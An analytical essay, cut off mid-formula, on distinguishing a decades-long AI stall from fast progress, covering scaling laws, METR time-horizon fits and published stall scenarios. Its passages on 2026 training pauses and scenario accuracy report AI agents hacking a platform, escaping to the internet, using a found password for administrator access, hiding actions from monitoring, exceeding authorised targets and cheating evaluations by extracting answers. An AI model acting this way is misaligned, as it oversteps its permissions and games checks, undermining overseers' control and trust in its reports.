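# A decades-long stall in AI or rapid progress to general AI: what evidence would tell them apart

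## Scaling, general AI and what a long stall would be

General AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. In a long stall, it stays out of reach for at least twenty years because the techniques behind today's leading systems stop short of it and researchers find no adequate replacement. The rival possibility is that those techniques, with additions of the kind developers already make every year or two, lead to general AI fairly soon.

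Governments have begun to prepare for a wide range of outcomes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, from a near halt in progress to systems that match or surpass people at most tasks. It was written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also covers a range, but its lowest scenario has somewhat more progress than the OECD's. Neither document assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

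### How developers build today's systems

The core of a leading AI system is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and other data. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over many adjustments, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

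Progress at this stage has a standard measure, cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gave to each token that actually followed. Lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published some of its internal figures in November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model under the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, its successor GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If the logarithm is the natural one, the typical probability on the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. OpenAI calculated these figures on an evaluation set of its own, so they say little about how it compares with other companies.

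A model's loss, or prediction error, falls fairly regularly as developers increase its parameters, training data and computation ("compute"). A scaling law is a formula fitted to that relationship. Developers have relied on it heavily. Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010 the parameters of leading models have grown 2.4-fold a year, their training data 2.6-fold and their training compute more than fourfold. But scaling laws forecast only loss, and inferring abilities from loss is guesswork. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand that useful step-by-step reasoning would appear near a loss of 0.91, or striking skill in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. He expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

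A pretrained network is good at continuing text but much less dependable at solving problems. Since OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, developers have therefore added a large amount of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily. The system attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass certain tests. An automatic checker scores the attempt, and sometimes the steps along the way, and training then strengthens whatever led to a good score. Because the system is no longer copying examples, it can in principle outdo the people who wrote them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found moves that human commentators had not expected. The weakness of this kind of training is that it needs a checker. Hobbs and colleagues note that its gains appear to carry over to other kinds of task less well than gains from pretraining. How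 much less is one of the main points in dispute between sceptics and optimists.

Developers can also apply more compute while the system is in use. A "reasoning model" writes out its working before it answers, tries alternatives and checks them. This helps it with hard problems, much as a person does better with an hour than with ten seconds. With access to a web browser, a place to run code or a desktop, such a model becomes an agent that can carry out a chain of actions. Below, "current techniques" means the combination of pretraining, the reinforcement learning that follows it, and extra compute and software tools at the time of use.

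Researchers measure what the package achieves with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, AI systems went from slightly better than chance in 2023 to better than human experts by 2025. On another, which covers precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the leading system's output as good as or better than a human's 47.6 per cent of the time. Such results need cautious reading, both because real jobs are seldom so precisely specified and because benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores get so high they have almost no room to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Progress on that tier will look flat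 from now on because of the test's ceiling, whether or not AI keeps improving.

### What counts as general AI

Whether a long stall happens depends on how general AI is defined, and published definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this includes nursing and plumbing. The OECD rates systems on nine scales, two of which concern physical manipulation and robots, with 5 as roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 were at 2 or 3 on all nine scales. The Government Office for Science considers only cognitive tasks, and separates systems that match most humans at most of these tasks from systems that outperform experts at virtually all of them. The definition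 at the head of this section falls between those two levels and adds a condition on cost, because a system that could do a clerk's work but cost ten times a clerk's wage would not displace many clerks.

These differences began to matter in practice in September 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen reported that the company saw the model as the likely onset of AGI. According to Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, and Brockman was giving his personal opinion that "we're there". If the model were general AI as defined here, a long stall would already be impossible. But at least one sizeable exception remains, because designing AI systems is well-paid cognitive work and people still have to do part of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of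 OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said at the end of November that current models cannot yet create their own successors without human involvement and understanding, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who predicts a long stall makes two claims. One is that current techniques will fall short of general AI. The other is that no adequate successor will arrive for decades. Call them the shortfall claim and the no-successor claim. The probability of a long stall is then

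P(long stall) = P(shortfall) × P(no successor for 20 years, given a shortfall).

Someone who is 70 per cent sure of a shortfall, and who thinks the search for a replacement would then have a 15 per cent chance of failing for twenty years, should put the chance of a long stall at about one in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a person can be a firm sceptic about today's AI and still think a long stall unlikely.

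Evidence about whether current methods will fall short comes from the systems themselves, namely how they cope with problems unlike those in training and whether each further increase in compute improves them less than the last. To judge whether a successor to those methods will be found, we have to look at the research field: how often it has replaced a failing method, how many people and how much money are devoted to the search, and whether AI itself speeds up the search.

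Much of the technical scepticism supports only the shortfall claim. Hobbs and colleagues cite researchers who hold that AI systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and by interpolation between known examples, with vast knowledge compensating for weak reasoning. Other researchers dispute this and point to signs of real abstraction inside the networks. If the sceptics are right, there could be a ceiling, and getting past it would take a more flexible and data-efficient way of reasoning. That would mean the field needs a new idea, but not that the idea is forty years away rather than two. A scientist who calls language models a dead end and works on an alternative is in effect betting against a long stall. The British scenarios also leave the length of a stall open. In their slow futures, progress has weakened by 2030 and fundamentally new architectures seem necessary, but in the outlook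 to 2040 developers are still looking for them and may make a sudden breakthrough.

The arrival of reasoning models shows how current techniques could be insufficient without progress stalling. Hobbs and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for reasoning as a notable departure from training a model to predict the next word. A critic who said in 2023 that pretraining alone would not be enough may well have been right, though nobody tested this by continuing with pretraining alone. Any shortfall made little difference to the pace of progress, because developers released models that used an additional method within about a year. Once a new method works, people count it among the current techniques and forget the shortfall it repaired. The test is therefore fair only if "current techniques" continues to mean those that developers were using in late 2026.

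According to the OECD paper, some useful innovations are likely before 2030, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is decent evidence that the field is not short of ideas. It is weaker evidence than it looks against a twenty-year failure to find a successor, because most efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, while a successor would have to supply an ability that is missing.

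### Four things that resemble a long stall

The outcome closest to a long stall is a slowdown, in which capabilities keep improving but at a clearly lower rate than before. The OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a system completes in half of its attempts, and assumes that each doubling of this length takes 30 per cent longer. Its figures for software imply a time horizon of about two hours in 2025 and reach two days in mid-2030, which is consistent with each doubling taking 30 per cent longer than the one before, starting at around seven months. Under the same rule, twenty years would bring about nine doublings and a time horizon of some 1,200 hours, or seven months of one person's full-time work. This is not a forecast, but it shows that systems can improve a great deal even in a slowdown that keeps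 getting worse. If general AI needed a longer time horizon than that, the slowdown would amount to a long stall, despite twenty years of rising scores.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, can move at a different pace from technical progress. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, worries about liability, reliability and public acceptance hold adoption down, and AI adds very little to economic growth even though it writes nearly all code. Disappointing productivity figures are therefore compatible with fast technical progress. Under the OECD's "Progress Stalls", firms go on adopting and adapting existing systems for years after the technology has stopped improving, so the economy could look lively during a stall.

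A collapse in funding is harder to distinguish from a stall, because each can cause the other. If investors leave because interest rates rise or a war disrupts trade, developers cannot afford larger training runs, and progress slows before anyone learns whether the techniques had further to go. Investors may also leave because a very expensive model turned out barely better than the last, in which case the collapse is a symptom of a technical shortfall. The order of events is the best clue. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes the second case in one ending of its scenario "The Plateau". AI shares crash only after a leading company uses five times more compute than any public model has had and gets modest gains in reliability and planning. Funding was already declining before that run,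 however, so the order of events does not fully separate the two causes even in this scenario.

The remaining possibility is a deliberate pause, and there were real examples in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning, and *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed a temporary halt of its own, after its agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause that ANI reported had lasted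 11 days. Late in September OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

As of December 2026, OpenAI is training and releasing models again, while Anthropic is delaying its next one. Amodei's essay of 30 November, quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), announces that pretraining will be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its alignment (making it behave as people intend). According to UNN, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January, and will wait 14 days before letting any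 new frontier model help build the next. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei is not calling for a general halt, which he still considers "infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing in October had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. It is unclear whether this is the same delay or an earlier one.

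A company with a disappointing model has good reason to blame a delay on safety, but OpenAI's safety explanation seems fairly credible. Two outside evaluators, the non-profit METR and Redwood Research, found real vulnerabilities in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Training restarted after the company made repairs, and the replacement for the shelved model arrived within two months. OpenAI says the replacement beats Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's current delay is harder to judge, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company lists training delays among the risks to its revenue, so the delay does cost it something, but the model it eventually releases will be better evidence of whether the delay hid a technical problem.

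Longer pauses may follow. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, partly in terms of perplexity (the exponential of the loss described above), and commit not to cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea. If the industry adopted it, the best published loss could stay at the agreed value for years. On a chart, this would look the same as a technical ceiling. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know about the agreement and whether anyone outside it had gone further.

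### What the published stall scenarios describe

Four published scenarios come closest to a stall. They differ a good deal in what brings progress down.

| Scenario | What holds progress back | What systems can do at the end | What they still do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | Existing methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025 and no major innovation follows; a drop in investment or restrictive policy could have the same effect | Short, clearly scoped tasks; some university-level mathematics; software tasks of 4 hours | Learning new skills, long or novel tasks, robotics, group conversation |
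| "Slow Burn", Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Scarce compute, limits of current architectures and poor data for specialised work, all after 2028 | Nearly all coding; better than experts in verifiable fields; the work of a competent assistant on well-scoped tasks | Novel insight, open-ended tasks, retaining skills learnt after release |
| "Open Frontier", Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and compute after 2028 | The same as in "Slow Burn" | The same as in "Slow Burn" |
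| "The Plateau", Özcan and colleagues, July 2025 | Good training data runs out, agents trick their automatic checkers, funding dries up | Specialised agents for coding and accounts; small models that run on a phone | Reliable planning and long workflows (in one of its two endings) |

Only "Progress Stalls" explicitly states both claims of a long stall, that existing methods reach their limits and that no innovation on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) appears. It also allows falling investment, public caution or policy to cause the stall, so it covers cases in which the techniques were not at fault. The two British scenarios are slowdowns, because even the lowest capability score on their own scale means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The slowdown in "Open Frontier" comes from a war over supply chains rather than from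 limits in the techniques, and such a war would slow any technology that runs on advanced chips.

Some of these descriptions have quickly become outdated, "Progress Stalls" most of all. That scenario used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that task lengths would level off at double their value at the time, reaching four hours for software in 2030. The Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement of about 12 hours, at the same 50 per cent success rate, for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. In mathematics, a system that scores 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath is well beyond the "some university level" work the scenario describes.

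The evidence on computer use is less clear. The scenario allows for tasks that take a person three minutes. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, but that is the model's running time in a simulation, and we can't infer from it exactly how long a person would need. As for losing track of long tasks, Anthropic's filing describes test sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which its models reached outside computer systems. One of them kept working at an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. This is stronger evidence of persistence than of good judgement. The scenario's remarks on learning after release, robots and group conversation may well still hold, because scores in software and mathematics don't measure these.

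This evidence rules out a halt at the 2025 level, but not a ceiling higher up. Someone who expects a long stall can still predict a higher plateau. Revising the prediction this way is legitimate once or twice, provided they say where the new plateau is.

The British scenarios started from a higher base and fit late 2026 much better. The systems they describe speed up AI research without fully automating it, which matches Amodei's account of current models. The fit is less certain on novel insight. Pachocki says that after an upgrade to the model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to arrive one after another. If mathematicians confirm those results, AI has already exceeded the scenarios' 2030 description in that field. However, mathematical results are unusually easy to check, and in the scenarios AI already has an advantage wherever that is true.

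"The Plateau" has been least accurate in its assumptions. Özcan and colleagues assumed that progress would flatten by late 2026, with training data exhausted and money scarce. Instead, OpenAI claims that its loss curve improved much faster in 2026, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. The paper was more accurate about agents that trick their checkers. In a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards. OpenAI reports a rate of zero for Astra on the same test. Such misbehaviour has led to pauses, but there is little sign so far that it has held back capabilities.

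None of the four scenarios lasts long enough to be a long stall. A stall that began in December 2026 would have to continue until the end of 2046, but the OECD and British narratives stop in 2030 and "The Plateau" stops in 2029, and in one of its two endings the plateau ends as early as 2027. The closest thing to a multi-decade case is the OECD paper's historical comparison with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound and makes faster flight impractical. That plateau has lasted for decades, and engineers know exactly what causes it. For AI, the paper lists candidate limits (weaker returns to scale, shortages of data and compute, a loss of investment) but no barrier as firm as drag. A scenario for a long stall would have to identify such a barrier or explain why well-funded researchers,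 who by then would have capable AI systems to help them, still couldn't find a way forward in the sixteen years after 2030.

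## Why a growth curve alone cannot reveal a plateau

There is no known physical barrier to progress, so much of the argument about a stall is about the shape of a chart. If progress is levelling off, the curve should bend. The most debated chart, from the non-profit METR, plots each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

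Steady doubling is exponential growth, and if it lasts, AI systems will eventually handle projects that take people months or years. But the lower half of an S-curve looks almost the same, and the difference between the two can stay within measurement error until the S-curve has already begun to flatten.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The lengths range from about a second to more than 20 hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

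To get from these marks to a single number, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours but the 80 per cent horizon is about 70 minutes.

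A 12-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes people, not to how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. According to METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would often need less time.

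The series since GPT-4 looks like this, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

| Model | Original suite (170 tasks) | Revised suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
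| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), May 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | – | 11.3 hours (5–40), not robust |

The two columns differ because METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, doubling the number that take eight hours or more. The change lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. On the revised suite, the doubling time is 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019.

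METR then found a mistake in its method. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected this on 3 March, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). The table's figures for models up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction, but the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes it.

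Even the corrected figures depend heavily on choices that could reasonably have gone the other way. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If METR instead counts the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon falls to nine hours, because the better record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50 per cent sooner. In January, before either of these results, one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the measure's precision (METR, 2026).

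### Exponential and logistic growth

An exponential curve for the time horizon at date T has the form

h(T) = A × 2^(T/d),

where A is the horizon at the starting date and d is the doubling time. The logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, adds a ceiling L and an inflection date T₀, when growth in minutes per month is at its fastest:

h(T) = L / (1 + 2^(−(T − T₀)/d)).

(METR uses a logistic curve too, but for a different purpose. Its curve relates one model's success to the length of the task, whereas this one relates the horizon to the calendar.)

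Well before the inflection, the power of two in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is approximately the exponential L × 2^((T − T₀)/d). Suppose the ceiling is 200 minutes and the early doubling time is seven months.

| Date relative to the inflection | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 35 months before | 6.3 min | 6.1 min |
| 21 months before | 25 min | 22 min |
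| 14 months before | 50 min | 40 min |
| 7 months before | 100 min | 67 min |
| At the inflection | 200 min | 100 min |
| 7 months after | 400 min | 133 min |
| 14 months after | 800 min | 160 min |

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and the gap between the two curves doesn't get that large until the inflection, when half the climb is over. Measuring a series of models gives more information than measuring one, but some scatter remains because models released on the same day differ in ability. Fourteen months after the inflection, the gap is fivefold and obvious.

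Waiting a year or so can therefore rule out a low ceiling, but it does little to rule out a high one. When the exponential curve reaches ten hours, a logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 1,000 hours (about half a year of full-time work) would be at 9.9 hours. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours (five working years), it would be at 9.99. No test of software tasks could distinguish 9.9 hours from 9.99, yet the first ceiling might prevent general AI and the second might not.

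METR makes a similar point when explaining why it does not fit a logistic curve to its tracker data. With data from only the early part of an S-curve, small differences produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also considers the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The first reason is stronger, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a ceiling.

A single S-curve, however, cannot reproduce the acceleration in METR's data. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, even while the absolute growth, in minutes, is still rising. In METR's data the percentage rate rose. Even on the original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period. Anyone who thinks AI progress is S-shaped therefore has to explain why it sped up.

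### The case for an inflection in 2025 or 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, is the most detailed attempt to find a plateau from a growth curve. It fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models in METR's data, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. The paper reports that METR had also fitted a logistic curve but placed the inflection far in the future.

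The disagreement probably comes from how each side measures error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A curve that gives GPT-4 half its 5.4 minutes then has a squared error of about 7, while one that gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max half its 173 minutes has a squared error of about 7,500. Their curve therefore mostly describes the models of 2024 and 2025, whose horizons rose by a fairly similar number of minutes each month. They also treated each horizon as exact, although METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the fit, ranged from 75 to 350 minutes. If its horizon were at the upper end of that range, the data would show no bend.

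Their second model is more interesting, because it can account for the acceleration. It divides an AI system's ability into a base part, mainly from pretraining, and a reasoning part, from the later training that produces reasoning models. The two multiply:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R).

B and R are each an S-curve in the model's release date, R is zero for models without reasoning training, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Multiplication makes some sense, since reasoning helps a weak base model little but greatly improves a good one. In this account, base ability was flattening by 2024 because ever larger training runs had become too expensive, and reasoning models arrived just in time to keep the total rising. In the fit, the base part has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026.

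Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about stacks of S-curves. They take k logistic curves of equal steepness, with inflections at regular intervals α (at least 2, in units where each curve has the form 1/(1 + e^(−x))), and multiply them together. Before the first curve begins to bend, the product grows like e^(kx). In the middle stretch it follows roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).

Once the last curve has passed its inflection, the product stays between one quarter and one, so it can at most quadruple after that. In the middle stretch the growth rate is about k − x/α, so it falls by one each time another component levels off. The product keeps growing at a substantial rate as long as some component still has room to grow, and stops soon after the last one levels off.

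Air speed records have followed this pattern. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), which otherwise argues against Ge and colleagues, describes three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by the next. The record then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

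The theorem proves less about AI than it may seem to. A product of plain S-curves can never speed up in percentage terms, for the same reason that a single one cannot, but METR's series did speed up. The fitted model can speed up only because its reasoning factor includes a constant 1, so it stays at 1 until reasoning training begins and then climbs quickly. The theorem does not cover such a factor. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the factors multiply still needs a lot of testing. Their model is relevant to the shortfall claim, but it simply assumes that no other breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come, a question they leave open.

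As evidence that S-curves fit better, they report these mean squared errors:

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | The horizons themselves | 27.37 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | Passes and fails on individual tasks | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | The logarithms of the horizons | 339.93 |
| Two-part model, splines (flexible joined polynomials) | Passes and fails on individual tasks | 511.80 |
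| Two-part model, exponentials | Passes and fails on individual tasks | 2,874.67 |

The single S-curve's error is a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but the comparison is uneven because the single S-curve is the only one of the five that was fitted to do well on this score. The last row shows how much that matters. The two-part model with exponentials turns into METR's simple exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so if both had been fitted to the same target, it could not have done noticeably worse. Yet its error is eight times as large. The errors are also measured on the same 15 models that the curves were fitted to, and a curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always follows old data more closely. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair and present their work as a plausible alternative to METR's. When they published it as a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning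 conference, they dropped the question mark from the title and changed it to *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

### Later models against the two S-curves

New models provide a fairer test of the logistic fit than old errors do. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling its height there gives the ceiling. Ge and colleagues do not report that height, but it can be estimated fairly well from the models measured on either side. On the original suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July. The fit's typical error is only about five minutes (the square root of 27.37), so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

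Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded this when the preprint came out. METR had added it to its tracker seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, with an estimate of 289 minutes on the same original suite, but it is not among the 15 models in the fit. The interval around that estimate started at 110 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the curve.

The next leading models were a harder test of the curve. Opus 4.6 was measured on the revised suite, so the ceiling has to be converted before the two can be compared. The most generous conversion uses the largest increase that METR recorded for any model, 55 per cent for GPT-5, and raises the ceiling to about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes, more than twice that. A defender of the curve could use only METR's private tasks and also correct for errors in the estimated task lengths, which would lower Opus 4.6 to between five and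 six hours, close to the converted ceiling. But the same corrections would probably lower some of the earlier models too, and therefore the ceiling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at a minimum of 16 hours, at least three times the most generous ceiling, so a plateau at about three hours, beginning in 2025, did not happen.

Alexander gives the paper first place in a "hall of fame" of wrongly identified S-curves, ahead of official forecasts that repeatedly predicted solar power would level off. He suggests that when we don't understand what drives a trend, we should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the age of scaling began in 2019, this gives a median of seven more years and a 22 per cent chance of an end within two. But the estimate depends on which start date we choose. Counting from the first reasoning models in September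 2024, the same rule gave a better than even chance, as of May 2026, that the trend would end within two years. Alexander's rule is a sensible warning against declaring a plateau too early, but it can't show which trend we are in.

The two-part model does much better on these tests. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while the exponential keeps climbing, so any measurement before that date supports or undermines both about equally. If anything, both projections were too low. Continuing METR's seven-month doubling from the models of late 2025 gives about four hours in February 2026 on the original suite, or six to seven after the same generous conversion, but Opus 4.6 reached twelve.

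A rough calculation also gives the two-part model's ceiling. At the reasoning part's inflection in June 2026, both curves were at around six hours on the original suite. If the base part had almost stopped growing by then, the total could at most double, to about 12 hours, or about 18 or 19 on the revised suite. The readings of 12 hours and "at least 16" do not clearly exceed those limits. To refute the model, METR would need a reliable measurement of well over 20 hours, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

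METR's suite of 228 tasks has few long ones. None would take a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 would take eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated". Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, and the formula can only extrapolate it.

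The estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is counted, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If METR leaves those attempts out, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. Someone could use the first figure to argue that progress had been flat since Opus 4.6 in February, or the last to argue that the horizon had doubled more than four times in under five months. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best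 existing models.

METR had added no more models to its tracker by mid-August, so the chart's data end almost exactly where the two-part S-curve and the exponential begin to diverge.

### Scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent

METR's chart becomes noisy when its tasks become too easy for the models, whereas an ordinary benchmark score flattens smoothly as it saturates. Two papers from late 2025 took this flattening as a sign that AI itself was reaching its limits.

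*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that models gained 16.1 percentage points in 2021 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, but only 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi calls this diminishing returns, but yearly gains can shrink even when errors fall at a steady rate. If a model starts at 60 per cent and halves its errors every year, it will score 80, 90, 95 and then 97.5 per cent, and its yearly gains will fall from 20 points to 2.5. A gain of 3.6 points from 90 per cent even removes a larger share of the remaining errors (36 per cent) than a gain of 16.1 points from 44 per cent (29 per cent).

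The paper mainly argues against the idea that AI will soon improve itself explosively. As part of that argument, El Louadi also cites the smooth fall of prediction error as compute grows, with "no inflection point" in sight. Such a curve is hard to use as evidence that a ceiling is approaching.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark against training compute. He took an exponent from a well-known scaling law for loss, chose an S-shaped formula to convert loss into accuracy, and anchored the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve flattens near 95 per cent, and each tenfold increase in compute eventually adds only a percentage point or two. Shukla concludes that scale alone will not lead to general AI.

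On a test marked out of 100, every S-shaped formula has a ceiling at or below 100, however capable the models are. A ceiling of 95 may only mean that some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Shukla also uses a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for general AI. His curve reaches that score at roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations, about the compute he assigns to Claude 4.1. By that standard, general AI was already available in 2025, but there was still much cognitive work that people could do and Claude 4.1 could not. The stand-in therefore fails, and the gap between scores of 90 and 95 does not measure how far away general AI is.

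### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The usual way round a capped test is to combine many tests of different difficulty, so that harder ones take over as easier ones fill up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies on a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

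p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

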